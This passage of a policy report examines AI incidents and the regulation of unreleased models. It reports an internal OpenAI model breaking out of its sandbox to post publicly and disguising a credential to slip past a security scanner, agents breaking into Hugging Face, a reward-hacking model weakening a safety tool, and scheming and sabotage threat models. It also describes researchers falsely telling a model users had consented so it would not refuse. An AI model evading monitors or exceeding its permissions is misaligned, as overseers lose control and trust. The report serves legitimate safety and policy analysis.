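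METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It initially lasts eight weeks, covers records from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. AISI also intends to have METR review its incident. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether a developer's remedies address the cause, which could take weeks or months and was not possible in the six days at OpenAI.

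### Why the reports give no accident rate

About one in 12 of AISI's runs included an unsanctioned action, while Anthropic's first review found a break-in in about one of every 23,500 runs. These rates are a poor guide to which tests were safer, because every AISI run had an open internet connection, whereas Anthropic counted all runs in which a connection was possible. Calculating a meaningful rate would require knowing how many runs combined a hacking task, reduced safeguards and a working connection.

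Even AISI's figures are difficult to generalise. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. But one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. Some of the nine runs therefore influenced others, so the rate for an agent working alone could be much lower. OpenAI's 700 agents are an extreme example of the same problem, since most of them joined an attack that others had organised and together they count as one accident.

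The reports also come from organisations that kept records, searched them and published what they found. The Los Angeles Times notes that several other AI companies have disclosed incidents. But a developer that never searches its records has nothing to disclose, so it may look safer. Anthropic began searching only because of OpenAI's announcement, and its first search missed the January break-in.

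## Legal analyses and company reports on the internal use of unreleased models

Leading AI companies often use a model internally for weeks or months before releasing it. Laws in California and New York require large developers to send regulators summaries of the most serious risks from internal use, but the summaries are confidential and neither law requires anyone to check them. Most of what outsiders know about internal use comes from what the companies choose to publish.

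### How long and how widely developers use unreleased models

An early version of Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on 7 April. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) argues that the internal period has become shorter since GPT-4, citing three weeks of safety testing for GPT-5. But three weeks is only how long the evaluators at METR had the model, and the paper notes in a footnote that OpenAI may have tested it for longer. Three models are also too few to establish a trend.

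Staff use these models to write and review code, analyse data, look for security problems and design experiments. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) cites a 2025 statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. The figure doesn't measure AI's share of the research, since an engineer may still choose the problem, decide how to approach it and check what the model has written.

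Delaney and colleagues suggest more informative measures. A company could report what share of the engineering tasks in its own codebase a model can solve, or how much computing power goes to AI-designed and human-designed experiments. It could also give the same research tasks to people, AI systems and mixed teams, and compare the results.

The version staff use may differ from the eventual product. Kwon and Casper note that developers often use "helpful-only" models, which try to comply with any request, because refusals hinder research. An internal model may also be able to change the company's code, start training runs and use other AI systems, whereas a customer's chatbot has no access to the developer's servers.

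### How internal use could cause harm

Stix and colleagues describe two main dangers that arise when a company uses AI to automate its own AI research. The first is that the company loses control of its models. They are most concerned about "scheming" models, which covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. A scheming model that helped build its successor could influence what the successor learned and gain access to more of the company's resources.

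Delaney and colleagues write that a model might corrupt the artificial text used for training, the reinforcement learning tasks, the safety tests, the training code, or the AI systems that grade other models. Suppose the imagined company's programmers let their unreleased model write safety tests for the next one. If the tests are too weak, the next model passes and gets wider permissions, and it may then help write the tests for a third. People could stop this at any point by checking the work, but checking becomes harder if automated research moves much faster than they can read.

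A model without hidden goals can also cause this kind of trouble, because an accidental mistake it makes in shared code can affect every later project that uses that code. Delaney and colleagues call such mistakes important but leave them out of their guide, which covers deliberate misbehaviour by models and by staff. A company could therefore follow the guide closely and never mention that its coding model had broken something by accident.

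The second danger is that the developer becomes too powerful. A company with a better research model could improve its next model faster than its rivals, and use that model to improve the one after it. It might also stop releasing its best models to avoid helping competitors. Stix and colleagues fear that a company could, unnoticed, build up so much economic and political power that it disrupts democratic institutions.

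The evidence is weaker for the later steps of the argument. Companies use AI in their research. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment on reward hacking, a model that had learned to cheat weakened a safety tool it was asked to help write. This gives the first danger some support, but a fault in one experiment falls far short of showing that a model could steer its successors unnoticed. The second danger also requires that rivals fail to catch up, that a lead in research turns into power over other people, and that governments don't notice in time. Stix and colleagues present their scenarios as illustrations and acknowledge that outsiders know little about how companies use their models.

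### OpenAI's pause in internal use

In July 2026, OpenAI described problems with an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, the company had announced that the model had disproved a mathematical conjecture. Previous models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

In one internal test, the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model. Staff had told it to post its results only on Slack, but the benchmark's instructions asked participants to post them publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then followed the benchmark's instructions and posted on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method and used it to set new records. In another case, the model disguised a login credential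 so that a security scanner would not recognise it, and wrote in its reasoning that it was trying to get past the scanner.

OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. The company also trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks and built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions. Checking actions one at a time hadn't been enough, because several harmless-looking steps can add up to something nobody would approve. The monitor can halt a session and prompt the user to review it.

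OpenAI then replayed a small set of earlier cases. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

OpenAI gave no figures for how much the monitor caught, and it assigned the severity ratings itself. One of the "low-severity" cases was a command that would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine, and it did no damage only because it timed out. The account appeared on 20 July, the day OpenAI linked its own test agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. Its reassurance covers the internal use of one model, and it offers little information about the company's other work with unreleased models.

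### Whether the laws cover internal use

Kwon and Casper examined the European Union's AI Act and its Code of Practice, California's and New York's laws, and a proposed federal law, and identified three gaps. It can be unclear whether the rules apply to internal use. The rules require assessments at particular times, while internal systems change continuously. Regulators also cannot independently find out what a company is running. The texts of the two state laws support much of this analysis, but not every detail.

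The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer must publish a report on a new model only when it releases the model to others.

Other parts of the law do cover internal use. A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework that describes how it manages "catastrophic risk" from using its own models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must also explain how it protects the weights of unreleased models. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing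 a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. A developer would not have to mention that it was gaining too much power, the second danger Stix and colleagues describe.

Kwon and Casper's main criticism of SB 53 is that it never defines "extensively". A developer's framework must explain how the developer reviews risks before it uses a model "extensively internally", but "extensively" could refer to the number of users, the hours of use or the importance of the work. The word appears only in that requirement, and the duties to manage risks from internal use and to send summaries to the state apply to any internal use. The gap is therefore narrower than Kwon and Casper suggest when they describe extensive use as the threshold at which a developer's obligations begin.

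New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies most of California's definitions, including the one for "deploy". Illinois has a similar law, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

It is less certain how the EU's AI Act applies to internal use. The Act covers a system that a company puts into service for its own use, but its duties for general-purpose models begin when a model is placed on the market. Kwon and Casper connect the two through Recital 97, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act, under which a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Most internal use involves such a system, because staff give the model tools and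 connect it to company computers.

However, the same recital excludes a developer's own model if it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could probably rely on this exception for a model that plans its office space, but could have trouble claiming it for one that helps build its next commercial model. The Act also exempts systems made solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that speeding up commercial development does not qualify. They acknowledge that the important boundaries are untested. Delaney and colleagues also say that the Act applies less clearly to internal use than the state laws do.

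The first gap is clearest in the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers to provide code, training data and model weights on request, but its ban on deploying a model without complying applies only when the model leaves the developer's custody. A company could ignore the requirement without facing that ban as long as it kept the model in-house.

### Periodic reports on models that keep changing

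Under SB 53, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer can instead choose "another reasonable schedule" if it informs the office in writing. In New York, a developer can use a different schedule only if the regulator agrees. Kwon and Casper call the reports quarterly in both states, but only New York's regulator can hold a developer to a quarterly schedule.

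Mythos Preview was in internal use for six weeks before its announcement, about half of a three-month reporting interval. A company that reported at the end of January and the end of April could start using such a model after the January summary, find its dangerous abilities and announce it before the April summary was due.

An internal model can also change without anyone releasing a new version. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. Each change may look minor, but together they make the system much more capable. Kwon and Casper believe the state laws partly address this by requiring developers to explain when a modified model needs new disclosures. But this requirement refers to the public reports that accompany a release. Neither law has a similar requirement for a model that only the company's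 staff use, so the second gap is somewhat wider than they describe.

The European Code of Practice, which binds only the companies that sign it, addresses change more directly. Kwon and Casper report that signatories must re-evaluate a model when its computing power or tools change enough, and must update their safety reports when its capabilities change materially. However, the developer decides what counts as material, so it could treat each of a long series of small changes as immaterial.

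### What regulators can find out

The third gap is the hardest to close because few people outside the company see an internal model in use. Regulators have to ask the company about such a model, and they can't ask about one they don't suspect exists.

The state laws require summaries of risk assessments but not the underlying test results. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. That gives a company some reason to be honest, but the summaries don't contain the evidence the state would need to prove a violation.

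Employees could provide the evidence. SB 53 specifically protects employees who report serious dangers, but only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees, such as a programmer who noticed a model behaving strangely, would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report legal violations. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in the New York law. That law does require large developers to register with the state, so the regulator knows whom to ask, but the registration doesn't show which models they are using.

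Kwon and Casper expect European regulators to see mainly a general description of the company's safety procedures for internal models. A detailed report on a particular model is due only when the developer places it on the market. But they also read Recital 97 as meaning that internal use can count as placing a model on the market, in which case internal use should trigger the detailed report too. According to Delaney and colleagues, that report must describe how the developer has used the model to build, oversee or test other models, so regulators should eventually learn something about internal use, at least for models that reach customers.

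The table compares the rules as they apply to a large developer.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover internal use? | Probably in most cases, but untested | Yes, for catastrophic risks | Yes, for catastrophic risks |
| When are updates due? | When a model changes materially | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the regulator accepts |
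| How soon must a developer report an incident? | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| When did or will it take effect? | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

### Which incidents count

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, both state laws require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. In other cases, California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72-hour deadline starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has.

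These deadlines apply only to a "critical safety incident", which is defined narrowly. Loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a thief could copy an unreleased model without triggering the duty to report. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but only after it has happened.

The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if no harm results. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. OpenAI's long-running model arguably deceived its developer in this way when it disguised a credential to get past the scanner. The law leaves it to the developer to judge first whether such an episode shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's account does not mention a report to the state.

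In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to recommend ways to widen the definition to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents". Jefferson Public Radio links the order to that summer's break-ins by AI agents, which injured nobody. There would have been less need to change the definition if it had clearly covered those break-ins.

### Filings and proposed changes to the laws

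The public can't see how well the Californian system works. SB 53 exempts both incident reports and internal-use assessments from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised information about incidents every year, but the law does not require the office to cover the internal-use summaries. New York's first annual report is due in 2028. An undated guide for company lawyers, Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that California had not released its official reporting system and was offering only contact details on its website.

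An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to publicly disclose assessments of internal models, but legislators removed that requirement and made the summaries confidential, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold and far less for the leading developers. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

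New York's law can't have produced any filings before 2027. The governor signed the final amendment in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The European duties began in August 2025, but the European AI Office was not due to start enforcing them until a year later.

California is considering much stricter rules. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that in November 2026 state officials recommended independent safety testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. They also want the power to limit companies' use of AI to design its own successors, the activity that most worries Stix and colleagues. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed testers would have enough access to examine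 the models and would give regulators unredacted findings. The recommendations won't bind companies unless legislators pass them.

CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes two laws that Newsom had already signed in 2026, which set up a framework for independent audits and a state register of auditors. If those auditors could examine the evidence behind the internal-use summaries, they would fill much of the third gap.

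OpenAI also asked for stricter rules in August, proposing that SB 53 require developers to monitor models during training and testing, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*. A year earlier, the company had warned Newsom about the cost of differing state regulations.

### A proposed standard for internal-use reports

The state laws barely specify what an internal-use summary should contain. Delaney and colleagues propose a single standard that would satisfy the Californian, New York and European rules and exceed the legal minimum. They want each report to argue, with evidence, that using the model internally is acceptably safe.

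The argument has to cover two dangers: a model that misbehaves on its own initiative, and an employee or contractor who misuses it. For each, the company considers means, motive and opportunity. A model's means are its abilities, including any ability to hide what it is doing. The company judges motive by how the model behaves in tests, for example when it appears to be unobserved. Opportunity depends on the model's permissions and how closely people and software monitor it.

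Suppose a coding model is able to sabotage a training run but has never tried to in tests, and reviewers must approve every change it makes. The company could then base its safety argument on the model's lack of motive and opportunity. If managers later allow the model to change code without review, its opportunity increases and the company has to make the argument again. Delaney and colleagues would give it 14 days to submit the new report. They expect arguments from lack of ability to weaken as models improve, so that safety arguments will depend more on motive. Motive is harder to measure than ability or opportunity, because models sometimes behave better when they can tell they are being tested.

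The standard applies to any internal system that is riskier than everything the developer has released. A system may be riskier because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or comes from a new kind of training that makes hidden faults harder to rule out. A report every three months would catch small changes that had added up. This would deal with much of the second gap, although the company would still decide whether its risk had increased.

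Companies already publish some of this evidence. Delaney and colleagues report that before Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally, it carried out a 24-hour review that included checks on whether the model was deliberately underperforming in tests of dangerous abilities. According to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the company also trains some models to misbehave to test whether its monitoring catches them. Google DeepMind's safety framework describes precautions for high-stakes internal use, and OpenAI's calls for safeguards against both malicious insiders and misaligned models.

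These documents are useful, but a company that writes its own report can choose what to emphasise. Delaney and colleagues try to limit this by asking for the strongest arguments against the company's conclusion, a reason for each omission, and enough detail for others to repeat the tests. They would keep the material on insiders confidential, since an account of how a company watches its staff could help someone avoid being caught. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, also weigh the risks of disclosure against its benefits. Their proposal covers a model's capabilities, uses and safeguards, and the company's governance.

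### Internal use as a trial before release

The best defence of internal use is that it is a safer way to discover a model's faults than releasing it. A few employees use the model under supervision, and the company can withdraw it within minutes. OpenAI makes this argument about its long-running model. Limited internal use revealed faults that its pre-deployment tests had missed, and the company fixed them before more people had access. If it had released the model straight after testing, customers would have encountered the same faults.

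This is a good reason to try a model internally before selling it, but only if the trial is limited and closely watched, and some internal use is neither. A company that gives all its engineers a model with fewer safeguards and access to the company's most important code is relying on that model for its daily work. The effects of internal use can also reach outside the company, as the GitHub post showed. OpenAI acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

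The argument is also no reason for regulators to know less about a trial than about a release. The faults OpenAI found could matter to other developers with similar models, and the public learned of them because OpenAI chose to publish them. A company could often keep similar faults secret without breaking the law.

Kwon and Casper accept, however, that broad reporting rules could burden ordinary research, since a model under development may be in use while it is still being tested. A researcher who had to file a report after each small change would get much less done. If the regulator's security failed, detailed reports could also reveal trade secrets and show thieves which models were worth stealing.

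Delaney and colleagues answer the first concern by making a report's length depend on how much the risk has changed. A company could reuse recent test results, and a routine report might do little more than confirm the previous one and update a few figures. They do not estimate how much staff time this would take. The main duties in the state laws cover companies with revenues above $500 million, and four short reports a year are unlikely to slow research noticeably at companies of that size. Requiring a full report within 14 days of each major change would demand more, especially of a company whose models change every week.

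Kwon and Casper point out that banks, nuclear plants and drug companies already give regulators confidential information. American nuclear inspectors work on site, and drug companies submit clinical trial plans before the trials begin. AI regulators would need secure facilities and staff who understand the technology, both of which take time and money to put in place. Without such staff, more detailed reports would do little good, because nobody at the regulator could tell a sound safety argument from a weak one.

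## Ethics inquiries, staff accounts and audits of research practice

Unsafe research practices are ways of doing research that endanger people or weaken later safeguards. The best-documented case is an experiment in which University of Zurich researchers secretly used AI to argue with people on Reddit. Evidence about haste and weak oversight inside AI companies is much more limited, because outsiders mostly see what the companies choose to publish.

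### Choices and accidents

An unsafe practice, unlike an accident, is a decision, and it can be unsafe even if nothing goes wrong. In OpenAI's 2019 experiment, the score was reversed by accident, but letting the training run overnight when the raters couldn't stop it was a practice. Anthropic and its contractor left a test connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding, while AISI left its connection open on purpose.

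Someone who reads a study's plan can find an unsafe practice before anyone gets hurt. The Zurich ethics committee found several problems in advance but could not make the researchers fix them.

### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, the Zurich team posted AI-written replies there from accounts that looked like those of ordinary users. The team's draft summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how it did this.

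The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first processed the poster's last 100 posts and comments and predicted his or her gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. In the third condition, a model fine-tuned on replies that had earned deltas wrote in the forum's usual style. For each post, the software produced 16 replies, and a judge model chose one in a knockout tournament. An account then posted it, typically after about 15 minutes.

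| Who wrote the reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, in the forum's style | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

The personalised replies did better than 98% of the forum's most successful human debaters, so careless comments pulling down the human average don't fully explain the AI's advantage. Profiling people was the most intrusive part of the experiment, but it made almost no difference to the results and produced no clear scientific gain. If the three groups were about the same size, personalised and generic replies differed by about two deltas.

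The other results are also less certain than they look. The team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because it dropped posts that were later deleted. If people deleted posts more often after an unpersuasive argument, the success rates would be too high. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, an article in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, also criticises the lack of controls for bots and trolls, which may have been among the "human" users.

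Sources disagree about how many comments the accounts made. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives 1,783. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports 1,532, from 33 accounts, in the archive that the moderators later released. The draft's lower figure counts posts, and the team wrote the draft while the experiment was still running.

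### False identities and false consent

One of the accounts posed as a man who had survived statutory rape at 15, another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, and a third as a worker at a domestic violence shelter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the archived comments claimed a social, professional or personal identity, and that 65% appealed to first-hand experience. A language model has no profession or childhood, so all such claims were false. The shares depend on how they coded the comments, but even a much stricter count would probably leave hundreds of comments with false claims.

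The Zurich team said that a researcher had checked every comment for harm. If so, someone read and approved the comment in which the model posed as a rape survivor, which means the deception was a research practice and not an accident caused by an unpredictable model.

The team also gave false information to the model that profiled users. In its instructions, the team wrote that "the users participating in this study have provided informed consent" and told the model not to worry about ethics or privacy, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. None of the users had consented. The researchers presumably included the false claim to stop the model from refusing, which would mean they bypassed a safeguard as well as the forum's rules.

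### The ethics committee's advice

The researchers applied to a University of Zurich ethics committee in April 2024. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the application covered four studies on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate, one of them in online forums. The committee called the forum study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the team to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules fully.

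The team did not follow the last two pieces of advice. The forum bans undisclosed AI content, and the posters did not learn of the experiment until it was over. The draft nevertheless states that the committee approved the study. Both accounts can be literally true, because the university says the committee's opinions are recommendations and researchers are responsible for their own projects.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025. The moderators complained to the university, and on 26 April the CMV Mod Team (2025) revealed the experiment in a public post, *META*. The moderators alleged that the committee had authorised arguments based on people's values, and that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without consulting it.

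The university replied that it had investigated and formally warned the lead researcher. It promised stricter reviews, but said it could not forbid publication and considered the risks to users "minimal". In the part of the reply that the moderators quoted, the university does not explain how it judged those risks.

Within days, Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then apologised, decided not to publish and stopped using the data. The university said they did so voluntarily, though the legal threat must have made the decision easier.

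The main facts of the case are unusually well established because the researchers, the moderators and the university gave accounts that largely agree. The case came to light because the researchers disclosed it themselves. Many studies may never go to an ethics committee. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 finding that only 13.9% of the Reddit-data studies examined mentioned ethics review. Most research of that kind only reads what people have posted, so the figure doesn't show that experiments like Zurich's are common.

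### Whether the deception was necessary

The Zurich researchers argued that they couldn't have run the study if they had disclosed the AI, that the study's importance justified breaking the rules, and that people on this forum ask to have their views challenged. They also had a scientific reason to avoid volunteers, since paid participants who know they are being observed may not behave as they would in ordinary life.

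Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Sara Gilbert of Cornell University was more concerned about the forum, which can't serve its purpose if people suspect that they are arguing with bots. Users who asked for counterarguments had not agreed to be profiled or to read invented accounts of trauma.

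Later research weakens the claim of necessity. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments in which people talked with either a human or an AI and were not told which. All participants gave informed consent, and two review bodies approved the work. Researchers can therefore get consent without telling participants whether they are talking to an AI. The setting is more artificial than Reddit, which is a drawback. But the moderators said they would have refused permission for the Zurich study, and such a refusal should normally end a study, however useful the results might be.

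The Zurich draft also argued that AI-run accounts could blend into online communities, because no user had complained that the comments might be AI-generated. But Reddit told Research Live that it had identified most of the accounts before the researchers disclosed them. The moderators listed 13 accounts as still active, which would mean Reddit had already removed about 20 of the 33 in the archive.

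It is unclear whether a taxonomy of AI risks should place this case before or after deployment. The team used models that were already on sale, so a coder could class it as misuse after deployment. But the people deceived were research subjects, not customers, and the combined system was never a product.

### Research that creates dangerous capabilities

Some research is risky because of what it produces. In 2022 a group took a model designed to discover medicines and made it propose toxic molecules instead. Within six hours the model generated tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons, according to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of AI in cancer research. The group made none of the molecules and published the result as a warning, leaving out the details someone would need to use it.

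The experiment showed how easily someone could redirect such a model, but it didn't show that the new molecules would be as toxic as predicted. Publishing the warning alerted companies and governments to a danger they might have overlooked, but it also gave the idea to people who hadn't thought of it.

Models trained on biological data raise the same problem. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* points out that a model that helps design influenza treatments could also help someone make a virus more dangerous. Such models can increasingly predict results that once required experiments on animals, which could reduce risky laboratory work but also remove an obstacle for an attacker. The paper is about "upstream" reviews, which weigh a project's risks and benefits early. A reviewer can do little about a published model once people have downloaded it.

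AI safety researchers face a related choice when they deliberately build models that misbehave. Examples include the planted backdoors and "Hacker Opus", the version of Claude that Anthropic trained on defective tasks. The best argument for this work is that measuring whether a test finds a fault, or a remedy removes it, requires a model known to have that fault. For example, researchers could report how often a second backdoor erased the first only because they had planted both.

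The argument against deliberately training a model to misbehave for research is that the model might escape its test environment or be stolen, and that a published method might help attackers. The finding that 250 documents can poison a model helps defenders know what to look for, but it also shows attackers how few documents they need. A model trained to misbehave may also be a poor guide to faults that arise naturally, in which case researchers would take these risks and learn little.

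The danger of a faulty model depends largely on what it can do. A small model that writes gibberish after a trigger adds almost nothing to anyone's abilities, and most published experiments are closer to that than to a weapon. A leading commercial model that tries to attack other systems needs much stronger containment, because it already has the skills to do damage. Biological and chemical models pose a different risk, since even one that works as intended can give its user a dangerous ability. Approving or forbidding all such research under a single rule would therefore be a mistake.

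### Shortened tests and late documents

Suppose the managers of the imagined company plan six weeks of safety tests but cut them to two because a rival is about to release a similar model. Customers would see an ordinary launch. If the company published its test results a month late, or not at all, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had tested the model poorly or only reported the tests poorly.

Companies have a clear incentive to hurry. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. Six weeks of testing would take more than a third of that time. This makes shortened tests plausible, but it isn't evidence that any particular company has shortened them.

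Published dates are not much better. The dates known for GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, don't show how long OpenAI itself spent on safety tests. A fair comparison would need the planned and actual length of each test and a list of anything dropped.

Outside specialists check some of the companies' work, such as tests for hacking skills or deception. But Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that such checks cover how a company governs itself, including whether it follows its own safety framework.

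### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The most systematic outside comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It used 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for extreme risks from future AI), governance and information sharing. Most of the evidence was public. The institute also sent each company 35 questions, and five companies replied.

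Seven experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best. They judged companies against fixed standards, not against each other, but decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six areas. On a scale where an A is 4.0, the scores were:

| Company | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
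| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

Scores given to two decimal places are more precise than seven people's judgements can support. Large gaps between scores are more informative, although a low score can mean either poor practice or poor disclosure. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell which, and that it has to assume official reports are true. Its indicators also reward companies for answering its survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The endorsement indicator measures agreement with a policy more than it measures careful research.

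The index recommends that OpenAI stop its leaders from overruling the company's safety advisory group, and that it assess the risks of internal use before such use becomes widespread. It finds no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which did not answer the survey. It also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger limit.

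Some of the companies made their pledges depend on what competitors do. A serious argument for this is that a company that pauses alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. But the original promises were meant to bind a company when stopping would hurt it, and a promise that lapses under competition gives little protection against rushed development.

The index covers some hazards that arise before release much better than others. None of its indicators concerns the treatment of data workers, and the institute says it can't assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. OpenAI got the best grade for risk assessment because it ran a broad range of tests and used outside testers. The grade didn't cover how safely OpenAI ran those tests, and a few weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence, agents in one of them broke into Hugging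 Face.

### What staff and internal auditors can see

Employees can see things that don't appear in a public index, such as a cancelled test or an objection that a manager ignored. But their accounts are incomplete and can be biased. An engineer may know that her team lost four weeks of testing but not that another team ran the same tests. Someone who resigned after a dispute may remember it unfairly, and colleagues who stayed may keep quiet to protect their careers. A warning is more credible if it comes with dated documents or if several people confirm it independently.

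Companies also affect which warnings the public hears. The Future of Life Institute rates Meta's written whistleblowing policy as reasonable but says Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids someone to criticise the company. A company's survey answers about its policy would not reveal that problem. Warnings can also get lost inside a company, as they did at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack.

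Gomez and colleagues propose that AI companies use internal auditors, as banks and listed companies do. The auditors would report directly to the board and could examine test records, interview staff and check who had the power to delay or approve a release. They could find out whether the imagined company had cut its tests from six weeks to two, and who had agreed to the cut. Such reviews also cost less than repeatedly testing the models and go out of date more slowly.

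Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors would struggle to stay independent in a fast-moving company dominated by its founders. Their reports would normally go to the board, not the public. Unless the board was willing to delay a release on their advice, the auditors would have no more power than the Zurich ethics committee.

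## Explanations for the emphasis on release, tested against the evidence

News coverage and product law help explain why incident records and government documents concentrate on AI systems after release. They explain much less about the published lists of risks, which could include any danger their compilers thought of. The emphasis may also be correct, because a released model can harm far more people than an unreleased one. That is a good reason to give later risks more attention, but not to leave early ones out.

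### Inherited categories

Slattery and colleagues based their taxonomy of outcomes on the six areas in the 2022 conference paper by Weidinger and colleagues, partly because it and related papers were among the most cited they had found. When they tried to sort their database into the six areas, the risks that most often failed to fit concerned the safety and limitations of AI systems, attacks on those systems, and competition or weak governance. They revised the areas until the risks fitted, and six of the final seven still resemble the originals.

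The 2022 paper contains no pre-deployment risks, so it could have contributed to the emphasis on release. But it can't have produced the 62% figure directly, because the coders recorded timing with a separate scheme. A missing heading could hide an early risk inside a broader area, but the risk would still be counted.

The 74 documents may have borrowed from one another, however. The 2021 report by Weidinger and colleagues had 1,106 citations by November 2025, the most of any document in the review, so many later writers knew of it. If they copied its scope, their lists should also lack risks that arise before release. Yet most of the documents added to the repository since 2024 include at least one such risk, as does a 2023 taxonomy by Weidinger and other colleagues. Even if borrowing helped the emphasis on release spread, it would not explain how that emphasis began.

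Inheritance matters more for studies that use the finished scheme. The project that classified government documents and the survey of 272 experts both used the scheme's 24 subdomains. None of these subdomains separates weight theft or data labour from other problems, so neither study could report how much attention those two hazards received.

### What reaches the news

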